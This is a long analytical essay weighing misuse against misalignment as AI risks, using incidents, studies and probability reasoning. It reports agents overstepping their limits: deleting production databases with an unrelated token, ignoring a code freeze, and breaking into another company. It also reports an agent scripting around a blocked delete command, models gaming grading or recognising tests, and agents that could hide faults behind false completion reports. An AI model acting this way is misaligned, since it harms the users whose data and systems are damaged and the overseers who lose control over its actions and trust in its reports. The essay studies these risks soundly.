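Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Sabotaging a monitor is much more serious than cheating on a coding problem, because it would remove the means of catching other misbehavior. If capable models generally tended to resist control, that tendency should show up in tests like these.

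But a test that finds no sabotage, like a few years without a disaster, rules out only fairly high rates. After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate of sabotage could still be about 3 in 1,000. A model may also behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

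Anthropic's Evan Hubinger considers current models low-risk. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), he also puts the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within a decade. These views are compatible if the danger comes mainly from systems that don't exist yet. Hubinger has an interest in Anthropic's products looking safe, but someone trying to reassure customers would be unlikely to publicly give a one-in-ten chance of extinction. His view of current models is evidence against the claim that today's agents are on the verge of causing a catastrophe, but it doesn't support ignoring misalignment.

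No misaligned system is known to have caused mass harm. People have given AI agents an enormous amount of work in 2026, so if agents often acted against their users in seriously damaging ways, somebody would almost certainly have noticed. This is probably the strongest evidence that ordinary use is fairly safe today. It is much less reassuring about more capable systems, because agents that can carry out an attack like the one in July are new, and earlier agents would usually have failed at anything ambitious even if they were badly misaligned.

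### What would be stronger evidence

An incident without the mitigating circumstances of the one in July would be much stronger evidence that misalignment is dangerous. In such an incident, an agent with clear instructions, the usual safeguards and a task it could complete would still work against the people in charge. A case in which it hid its aim from people, or pursued the same unwanted aim across unrelated tasks, would be more worrying than any number of cheats on coding problems, because it would suggest a lasting goal. The evidence so far mostly suggests a habit of taking the easiest route to a passing score.

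Researchers could also test the cause directly. They could train one copy of a model on the original tasks and another on the same tasks without any that were impossible or rewarded cheating, then give both copies the same impossible test. If only the first copy broke out, the fault would be in the training tasks, and developers could fix it with enough care. If both did, the cause would be something more fundamental than those tasks. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, including how training produced the motives behind them.

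Incident counts would be far more useful if companies also published how much work their agents had done. If there were ten incidents in a million runs one year and 15 in a hundred million the next, the incident rate would have fallen by 98.5%, even though the press would report a 50% rise in incidents.

Evidence of safety would be most convincing if it came from situations that models can't tell apart from real work, and in which cheating seems likely to be rewarded and unlikely to be caught. It would have to hold for teams of agents as well as single ones, because Vaid's agents behaved so differently in groups. It would also have to hold as models become more capable. If each new generation were better at hacking but cheated less on tests it had never seen, the case for worrying about misalignment would be weaker. The experiment with o3 provides a specific target. If a model is honest for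 its own sake, the 78-point gap between the two copies should shrink almost to nothing, regardless of how the grader is described in the documents.

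## How human error at machine speed and misalignment make each other worse

The attack on Hugging Face happened because people mistakenly gave AI agents impossible tasks and because the agents broke into another company instead of giving up. Poll respondents have to choose between causes like these, but one often makes the other worse, and the speed of AI agents makes both worse.

### Why speed matters

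The number of harmful actions that happen before somebody steps in is roughly

harmful actions = actions per hour × share that are harmful × hours until someone stops them

Suppose a manager explains a refund rule badly to a clerk, who handles 20 claims an hour and gets 5% of them wrong. If nobody notices for eight hours, the clerk makes 20 × 0.05 × 8 = 8 wrong refunds. A group of AI agents given the same bad explanation, with the same error rate but handling 6,000 claims an hour, would make 300 wrong refunds even if someone stopped them after one hour. If the agents also hid the fault, perhaps by marking doubtful claims as checked, and so ran for four hours, the total would be 1,200.

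The agents and the clerk both get one claim in 20 wrong. The clerk would also make 300 mistakes in 6,000 claims, but over more than seven working weeks, which gives the manager plenty of time to notice. To limit the agents to eight mistakes, someone would have to stop them within 96 seconds.

It is tempting to ask how many of the 1,200 mistakes are the manager's fault and how many are the agents'. Suppose a clear explanation would have cut the share of wrong refunds from 5% to 1%. There are then four possible totals:

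| | Agents reveal the fault (1 hour) | Agents hide the fault (4 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation (1% wrong) | 60 | 240 |
| Bad explanation (5% wrong) | 300 | 1,200 |

The bad explanation alone adds 240 mistakes to the baseline of 60, and the hiding alone adds 180. Together they add 1,140, and 720 of those occur only because both faults are present. A clear explanation alone would prevent 80% of the 1,200 total mistakes, and honest agents alone would prevent 75%. These percentages add up to 155%, so they can't be shares of the blame, but fixing either fault is well worth it even if the other remains.

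The formula counts actions, not the damage each one does. Deleting one customer's record and deleting the whole database each count as one action, so a full estimate of harm would also multiply by the average damage per action.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a technician had missed one step, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock-market regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

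Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician copied the code to only seven, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. When trading opened, the old function started running again. It was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count and never retested the rest of the function. The server therefore kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades at about 1,500 a second.

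Knight could have stopped the trading sooner. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. While the system was still trading, engineers tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function there too.

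The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. The regulator concluded that, without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

Human error and speed were enough to cause this loss. Misalignment played no part, because the system contained no AI, had no goal of its own and followed its code exactly. Knight had already had a smaller warning in October 2011, when staff left test data in a live system and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without asking what else could go wrong in the same way.

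### Three deleted databases

Unlike Knight's servers, AI agents can choose a step that nobody asked for. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While doing routine work on a test copy of the company's system, it ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. This required an access token, which works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Nine seconds later, the live database and its backups were gone. The next morning, firms had no record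 of the customers who came to collect cars.

Crane thought three months of data were lost, but Railway, the hosting company, later recovered the database (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway blog).

People at both companies had made mistakes. PocketOS had left a token with full permissions where the agent could read it. Crane says the company had created the token only to manage web addresses and had no idea that it could delete data. Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's process made it too easy to create a token with more access than the work required. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but it carried out the same command immediately when a program sent it.

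Speed mattered differently here than at Knight. There was only one harmful action, but nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds.

The agent, for its part, took a destructive step that nobody had requested, using a token that nobody had given it for that purpose. It is less clear whether it was pursuing something its users didn't want or didn't know what it was deleting. When Crane asked it to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. If that is true, it destroyed the live data out of ignorance, and the misalignment lay in deleting anything without asking. But a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is the real one. The written rule that the agent "confessed" to breaking also referred specifically to commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code, so it covered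 databases only in spirit.

Both accounts come from people with an interest in the matter. Crane had contacted lawyers and mainly blamed Cursor and Railway, while Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, put more emphasis on how agents behave.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data engineering courses, blamed himself in a similar case that Fortune (2026) reported in March. He tells the story in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He wanted Anthropic's Claude Code to set up a new website alongside his existing one. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he refused. He also ran Claude Code in a mode that doesn't ask permission before each step. The file listing his existing systems was still on his old laptop, and when he moved it across, Claude unpacked it into its working folder. Claude then suggested deleting everything on the current list at once, and Grigorev agreed, not realising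 that the list now included his live database. Amazon, which hosted the database, had kept a hidden copy and took 24 hours to make it available to him.

An earlier case looks more like disobedience. In July 2025, according to Fortune (2025), an agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, although he had declared a freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system should change. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

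Grigorev approved the command that deleted the database, so his case is mostly human error at machine speed. Crane's agent acted on its own initiative under a loosely worded rule. Lemkin's agent, by his account, acted against a direct order, which makes his case the best evidence of misalignment among the three. The damage was much the same in each case. A news headline could describe all three as an AI deleting a company's database, and an incident database might well file them together.

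### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed about 120 children, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised by The Decoder. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a United Nations mission that reported 157 deaths in all.

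*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military inquiry found American forces were probably responsible for the strike. Senators demanded the full findings in July, but Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from officials talking to journalists, and some of those officials may want to protect colleagues or a supplier.

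The mistake is fairly well established. The US military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier and never updated its main records. The Chinese broadcaster CCTV, relaying American reports, says commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

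Speed made it harder to catch the mistake. American forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and other information into one picture of the battlefield, and suggested which unit should attack a target and how. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven condenses hours or days of work into minutes. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Checking each one for half an hour would take 500 hours, or a full shift for more than 60 people.

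Accounts of the AI's role differ. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably reflected a common kind of human error in war. The newspaper added that Claude helps to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. By September, people involved in the Pentagon's review were listing over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old images and staff cuts, according to a Bloomberg investigation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that investigation, but its headline goes further than the findings. Both accounts can be right, because relying too much on a machine is a human error.

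It is also unclear whether anyone saw a warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the targeting platform had built-in alerts. But CCTV relays claims that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information for them, and Palantir says that spotting flaws in intelligence isn't its responsibility. The software may have worked and people dismissed its alerts, or staff may have relied on it for a job that nobody had given it, or both may have happened in different offices.

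None of these accounts describes misalignment. Even if Maven recommended the school as a target, as Bloomberg reported, a system that recommends a site because its records list the site as military is doing what its operators set it up to do. It would be misalignment if, for example, the system had learned to suppress its own warnings to produce targets faster, but nothing published so far suggests that.

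### How vague instructions become wrong goals

Human error and misalignment can also directly make each other worse. An agent works from its interpretation of a task, and Abdelwahab warns that this "interpretation can drift".

For example, suppose a manager tells an agent to clear the backlog of complaints by Friday. She wants them resolved, but closing them all unread would also clear the backlog. The agent's training largely determines which it does. An agent that has learned to do what people want will resolve the complaints or ask what she meant, while one that has learned to make tasks look finished will close them. A more precise instruction, such as to close no complaint without replying to the customer, would have left even the second agent fewer ways to go wrong.

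The agent's misbehaviour then makes the manager's error last longer. On Friday, she reads a misleading report that the backlog is clear, so she has no reason to think her instruction was vague, and she gives it again the following week. A clerk who had misunderstood her would probably have mentioned what he was doing. In the formula, the vague instruction increases the share of actions that are harmful, and the report increases the number of hours before someone stops them.

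Clear instructions aren't a complete solution. Lemkin's freeze was clear, and nobody can list everything an agent mustn't do. Whoever wrote the rule in Crane's case, for example, had thought of one kind of irreversible command, but the agent used another.

### When trust removes the check

Companies often answer such worries by promising that a person will review the AI's work. The review helps only if that person would notice a mistake.

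AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a controlled study by its authors, in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. The participants worked under four conditions: without AI, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

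When the predictions were most accurate, participants were 53–67% better at telling emergencies from other cases than they were without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they were 96–120% worse. A fall of more than 100% means rating emergencies lower than other cases. For example, if nurses working alone rate emergencies 8 and other patients 3, the gap is 5 points. A fall of 100% would reduce the gap to zero, and a fall of 120% would put emergencies one point below the other patients.

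Most of the harm from misleading predictions came in routine cases that nurses handled easily without AI. Adding the AI's notes to its predictions made no significant difference, so showing people the relevant data wasn't enough to make them notice the mistake. The researchers think the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. They don't think participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the machine.

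An average can hide this problem. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time, with a gain of 60% when it is right and a loss of 108% when it is wrong, which are the middles of the ranges above. The average gain is 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 108, or about 52%. A hospital would have good reason to buy the tool, even though its nurses would be more worried about the wrong patients in one case in 20.

Most of the participants were students, and they were reading old records rather than treating anyone. The paper also promotes the testing method it uses. Still, the study compared similar decisions made with and without AI, which makes it much better evidence than anecdotes about people trusting machines too much.

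Older research supports this. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that the automated system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. Their error rates were around 55%, even though the information needed to catch the mistakes was available. The article adds that reviewers lose skill over time because AI now does the work that kept them in practice. A lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI may no longer notice that an important clause is missing.

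Suppose an AI system catches 95% of dangerous errors and a person independently catches 80% of those that remain. Then 1% get through. If the person simply agrees with the AI, 5% get through, although the company can still truthfully say that a human reviews everything.

Misalignment makes overtrust more dangerous because a misaligned system's mistakes may not be random. A faulty thermometer sometimes gives absurd readings, which warn people to check it. A system that has learned to seem right will look most convincing where that matters most to its score, even when it is wrong, so a tired reviewer would be a poor defence against it. In the experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, training on human approval made AI systems more persuasive without making them more accurate.

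However, adding a person isn't always safer. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) points out that US Navy pilots must keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier. The computer sets the right angle more reliably than they can, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely. Kahn concludes that requiring a human in the loop can create a false sense of security. But her example depends on a computer that does one well-understood task, and engineers understand today's AI agents far less well.

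### Haste and untested systems

Companies would find more of these faults if they spent longer looking. The nursing study came from a team that has tested AI tools in several dangerous fields, and every tool performed impressively by itself. According to AI Frontiers, that success created considerable pressure to deploy the tools before anyone had tested them together with the people who would rely on them.

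An AI that acts at machine speed can do a lot of harm even after a reassuring test. A run of 1,000 test actions with no harmful ones can't rule out a rate of 3 in 1,000, which at 6,000 actions an hour would mean 18 harmful actions every hour. To be reasonably confident of no more than one an hour, a developer would need about 18,000 harmless test actions in a row, and a company in a hurry to beat a competitor may well stop at 1,000.

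That calculation assumes the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real work. An agent that recognises tests and behaves better in them could pass all 18,000 and still do harm afterwards. A careful developer might discover this by watching the first real tasks closely and releasing the agent to a few customers at a time. A developer in a hurry would skip these steps and find out only when customers reported problems. Haste and misalignment therefore make each other worse, as the vague instruction and the misleading report do.

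Competition can produce haste even when nobody involved is especially reckless. GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* argues for adding a "structural perspective" to the usual concern with misuse and accidents, one that considers how AI changes the wider environment and responds to it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives the example of a fatal crash after a decision to trade safety for performance. It notes that one could equally call the crash an accident, since the engineers had also shown some incompetence.

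### The argument that the categories merge

Some researchers conclude from cases like these that misuse and misalignment aren't really separate risks. Grace argues this with a story about a business owner called Bob.

Grace imagines Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His company will thrive if he buys it and struggle if he doesn't. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years. Their ultimate goal is for certain businesses to succeed on paper, and a world devoted to that would be worthless. Bob buys one anyway, just as companies buy petrol vehicles while believing that climate change will be a catastrophe. Grace thinks the disaster required both Bob's misuse and the AI's misalignment, and she considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

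The harm in the story has two necessary causes. Bob's purchase would have been harmless if the systems' goals had matched people's, and the systems would have had no power if everyone like Bob had refused to buy. Bob foresees the harm and accepts it because it will fall on other people. He therefore isn't simply mistaken, but he also isn't a misuser in the strict sense, because he doesn't want the harm. A scheme with only malice, error and misalignment leaves out this knowing indifference, which may be more common than malice.

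Krueger similarly objects that calling an AI disaster an "accident" suggests nobody could have seen it coming, while calling it "misuse" suggests someone malicious wanted it. Krueger expects something in between, in which people who should know better release dangerous systems because they benefit and others bear most of the risk.

Several researchers disagreed in the comments under Krueger's post. John Wentworth associates "accident" with an obvious danger that nobody dealt with, as in most industrial accidents. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" is the word that suggests nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger thought this was a good point but worried that talk of accidents leads people to ask only for more careful developers, when competition would still push those developers to cut corners.

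Much of that dispute is about what "accident" implies, and it mostly disappears if "human error" explicitly includes careless deployment. Rob Bensinger's reply defends the underlying distinction as a natural one, because either the developers intended the terrible outcome or they didn't. If someone tried to use AI to become dictator but failed to make it obey, Bensinger would count that as an accident, since what the person wanted no longer matters once they can't control the system. This is a sensible way to predict what happens after control is lost, but it is less helpful for prevention, because stopping the would-be dictator beforehand would also have prevented the outcome.

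Richard Ngo proposes abandoning the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research he did at OpenAI, he argues that once AI systems are agents, people will misuse them by telling them to do something on their own. After that instruction, events may look just like those caused by a misaligned agent. Ngo suggests thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. A coalition could be a terrorist group, a law-breaking company or part of a state, and outsiders often wouldn't need to know whether the people or the machines were in charge.

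Ngo's best evidence is that the technical work overlaps. Software that detects misbehaving agents is much like software that detects criminal users. A model with a hidden instruction to turn harmful when a certain phrase appears poses much the same problem as a model that changes its own behaviour in certain circumstances. In both cases, researchers have to find the rare input that triggers the change.

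He also argues that who is acting can matter more than whether the cause is misuse or misalignment, because two kinds of misuse could call for opposite policies. If the main danger is terrorists building biological weapons, it makes sense to stop people downloading powerful models. If the main danger is governments building those weapons, the governments will have the models anyway, and wider access might help everyone else prepare a defence.

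A plan built around misaligned coalitions would not have helped at Knight Capital or PocketOS, though, because nobody there was trying to seize power. The idea of a coalition also overlooks some of the easiest prevention, which happens at the first step, perhaps the only point where misuse and misalignment differ. A bank can check a customer's identity before giving them a powerful agent, but this won't help if an honest customer gets a misaligned agent.

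### Cases with only one cause

If the categories had merged, every serious case would involve both a human fault and a misaligned system. We can test this by imagining one fault corrected at a time and asking whether the harm would still have happened. The last three cases below are hypothetical.

| Case | If the people had been careful and meant well | If any AI had done only what its makers and users intended |
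|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | No loss | Same loss |
| Grigorev's database | No loss | Probably the same loss |
| An obedient model helps its owner make a weapon | No weapon | Same weapon |
| A careful developer releases a system with a hidden goal | Same harm | No harm |
| Grace's business owners | No disaster | No disaster |

The clearest counterexample is a hypothetical government that trains its own model to design a nerve agent. The model does what the government wants, so there is no misalignment to correct. Making the model more faithful to the government would, if anything, produce a better weapon. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry that alignment techniques could increase misuse, which makes sense only if misuse and misalignment are different risks.

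A pure case of misalignment is harder to find, because somebody always chose to build and release the system. The fourth row describes a hypothetical developer who gives clear instructions, tests for months and releases the system in stages, but still misses a goal that the system has learned to hide. It is fairer to judge that release by what a careful person would have done with the information available at the time than by how it turned out. If every bad outcome proved that somebody was careless, human error would always be present by definition, and the claim that it was present would tell us nothing about the world. By the fairer standard, misalignment could cause a disaster without human error, though a mixture of the two seems more likely while companies are in as much of a hurry as they are now.

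Keeping the categories is also practical, because different causes need different defences. *Risk Areas* therefore groups dangers by whether the adversary is the user, the AI or nobody. A case can have more than one cause, but the causes are still distinct, just as two illnesses in one patient are.

### Brakes that work whatever the cause

Some defences help against several causes of harm because they shorten the time until someone stops it or limit the damage from each action. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its system so that anyone who deletes data, by whatever route, has 48 hours to undo it. That would protect a customer from a vengeful employee, a careless engineer or an agent with the wrong goal. Knight could have protected itself similarly by linking its $2 million limit to a control that stopped trading automatically.

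Such brakes are probably the best choice for an organisation that can't tell which danger is greatest, because they help whichever it is. They can't help when the harm is irreversible, as in Minab. In those cases someone has to check before the action is taken, and needs enough time to do it.

Safeguards also work less well against an agent that looks for ways around them. In his interview with Rootly, Grigorev recalls a social media post by someone who had blocked an agent from using a standard command for deleting files. According to the post, the agent wrote a short program that deleted them anyway. Knight's servers would have stopped at such a block, because they could only follow their code. Grigorev advises keeping agents away from the live database so that they have no way to delete it.

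## How far the evidence should move a ranking, and what has moved people

A government dividing a research budget between AI misuse and misalignment needs a view on which is the greater danger, though a company can keep AI agents away from its live database without one. The evidence is hard to combine because it ranges from blackmail in a fictional office to a count of Japanese data breaches. Putting numbers on the judgement shows how much each piece of evidence contributes and where two people disagree, although it doesn't make the judgement accurate.

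### A worked example

The claim has to be precise enough to turn out true or false, so it needs a time period and a measure. An example is that misalignment will cause more deaths than misuse from 2027 to 2036. Deaths that needed both causes could count towards neither total.

The next step is to choose starting odds, which are those a person would have given before seeing the evidence. Someone who thought the claim 25% likely had odds of 1 to 3. Each piece of evidence then gets a likelihood ratio. For example, someone might think an incident like the Hugging Face break-in had a 60% chance of happening by now if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The ratio is 60 / 30 = 2, and multiplying the old odds by 2 gives the new odds.

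Every number in this table is invented to show the method.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Misbehaviour in staged tests | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 33% |
| A break-in that nobody staged | 2 | 3 to 3 | 50% |
| Rising misuse | 0.7 | 2.1 to 3 | 41% |

The staged tests get a low ratio because researchers designed them to provoke bad behaviour and would probably have found some whichever danger is greater. Rising misuse gets a ratio below 1 because it is more likely if misuse is the greater danger. The ratio is only a little below 1 because the attacks of autumn 2026 were mostly data theft, and the claim is about deaths.

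Anyone who counts the break-in as evidence for the claim must also count the absence of a break-in as evidence against it. With the same figures, the chance of no such incident was 40% if the claim is true and 70% if it is false, a ratio of 0.57. A summer without one should therefore have lowered the estimate from 25% to 16%.

The final 41% means that misuse will probably kill more people. But the less likely danger could still have the greater expected harm, as with the dam and the road junction.

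### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence adds something new. A second newspaper report of the same train crash, for example, shouldn't be counted as a second crash. The staged tests and the break-in may share a cause, such as training that rewards models for reaching a goal by whatever method works. If so, someone who had already taken the tests seriously should have been less surprised by the break-in and should learn less from it.

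If the tests and the break-in overlap completely as evidence, they should together get a single ratio of 2. The odds become 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 to 3, and the probability is 32% instead of 41%. If they overlap only partially, someone who already knew about the tests might still give the break-in a ratio of 1.6, which makes the probability 36%.

Evidence of misuse can also overlap. The British, American and Japanese warnings of autumn 2026 may describe parts of the same wave of attacks. Giving each warning its own ratio of 0.7 would lower the 41% to 26%, but most of that drop would come from counting the same wave three times.

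### Which input matters most

Doubling any input has the same effect on the odds, so an input matters more when reasonable people could disagree about it more widely. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values from the first example.

| Input | Low and high values | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 to 10, 1 to 1 | 17% to 68% |
| Staged tests | 1, 3 | 32% to 58% |
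| Break-in | 1, 4 | 26% to 58% |
| Rising misuse | 0.5, 1 | 33% to 50% |

The starting odds matter most, and real disagreements about them can be far wider than this. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists in the subject, put the chance at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly people with excellent forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. To reach the concerned group's estimate, a sceptic would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 200, which is far stronger than anything in the invented example.

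The two groups spent part of April and May 2023 examining each other's arguments. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that missing information couldn't be the main reason they disagreed, because if it were, so much exposure to new facts and opposing views would have changed their views more. Someone who starts at 0.12% and someone who starts at 20% can both respond sensibly to the Hugging Face break-in and still be far apart afterwards.

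### Findings that would change the estimate

To avoid explaining away awkward results, people can write down in advance what would change their minds. Each row below lists something investigators could study and which result would favour each side.

| Would move the estimate towards misuse | Would move it towards misalignment |
|---|---|
| With the newest models, novices complete far more laboratory work than novices without AI | New trials again find little or no help |
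| After a deadly attack, investigators find that the attackers couldn't have managed it without AI | They find that the attackers' agent went well beyond its orders |
| Models trained without impossible tasks or rewarded cheating stop breaking out of tests | They break out anyway |
| Harmful incidents per million agent tasks fall as models become more capable | They rise |

Some news should hardly affect the ranking. A model that is much better at hacking could help both a thief and an AI agent trying to escape a test, so it makes both misuse and misalignment more dangerous without clearly changing which is worse. A new poll showing that most people fear misuse should also hardly affect the ranking, unless the respondents know something about AI that the reader doesn't.

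### A survey before and after a talk

Few people revise their opinions by multiplying ratios. Several researchers have measured what changes people's opinions, mostly by asking them the same question before and after they hear a warning.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies go largely unimpeded.

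Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because the middle answer moved up by one range. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times.

How much people moved depended on how much they said they had already heard about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
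|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly what one would expect if people were responding to the arguments, since newcomers had the most to learn. The groups also started with similar estimates, so newcomers didn't move further just because they began lower. The fall among experts means little because it comes from two people.

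But the newcomers may have changed their rankings too much. A skilled advocate can probably give a persuasive talk whether or not the conclusion is true, so being persuaded is weak evidence in itself. Listeners should give weight to the facts and arguments in the talk that would be hard to find if the conclusion were false.

The survey had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and it measured opinions only on the night of the event. Attendees had chosen to come to an event about AI killing everyone, and some may have raised their answers because they felt they were expected to. One of the two researchers was also the speaker. The survey had no question about misuse, so it can't show whether anyone's ranking changed. Someone who left more worried about misalignment may also have left more worried about engineered viruses.

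Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which could badly mislead anyone who used it in a calculation like the one above, because it is evidence about the audience, not about AI. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down. That result is 3,734 times as probable if each person had a 29-in-35 chance of moving up as it is if up and down were equally likely. The ratio is also the highest the data allow, because the 29-in-35 chance was chosen to fit the result. A prediction made beforehand that two-thirds would move up would have given a ratio of about 370.

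### Articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory has run similar tests with news items. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the first, in which 500 American and Dutch adults each read one article or watched one video about the danger of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% before to 20.3% after, and videos had more effect than articles.

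The participants also listed the events they thought most likely to cause extinction. After seeing the item, about 40% either added AI to their list or moved it higher, with a range of 26% to 64% across items.

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. All seven raised the average estimate of extinction risk, by 4 to 11 points. The largest rise followed an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky that argued for shutting down advanced AI development. Concern also rose, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

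The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people better. After an item from *The Economist*, 52% of participants ranked AI higher or newly mentioned it, compared with about 30% for two items from Fox News. With 50 people per item, the margin of error on that 22-point gap is about 19 points, so the gap is barely statistically significant. The items also differed in content. One of the Fox items showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, so the content may have mattered more than the outlet. The Fox video also raised estimates of the risk about as much as *The Economist* item did, which counts against the idea that trust in the outlet made the difference.

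Neither test had a control group. Someone who answers a question, reads an alarming article and immediately gets the same question again can easily guess what the researchers are looking for. The participants came from Prolific, a survey recruitment website. Peter Wildeford commented under Otto's summary that Prolific's unadjusted samples are unusually liberal and well educated. Both tests measured only the immediate effect. The Observatory also campaigns on this danger, so it has an interest in finding that warnings work.

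A warning can also persuade people for reasons unrelated to the evidence in it. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a study of 1,200 Americans for a master's degree at Oxford, found that fear and the credibility of the message most influenced how risky people thought AI was.

A higher estimate also doesn't necessarily lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public campaigns. They suggested that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge the speed of exponential growth and can't easily relate extinction to their own lives.

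### Whether one fear crowds out another

Some critics fear that warnings about rogue AI distract people from harm that AI is already doing. If these critics are right, evidence of misalignment could change the ranking partly by drawing attention away from other risks.

The best test of this is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants saw five headlines, with a few lines of text, about existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The results are more reliable than those of the before-and-after tests because each person answered the questions only once, and the questions were the same for every group.

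Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

The same headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The exception was the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten. But in the third and largest experiment, the rating rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 is unlikely.

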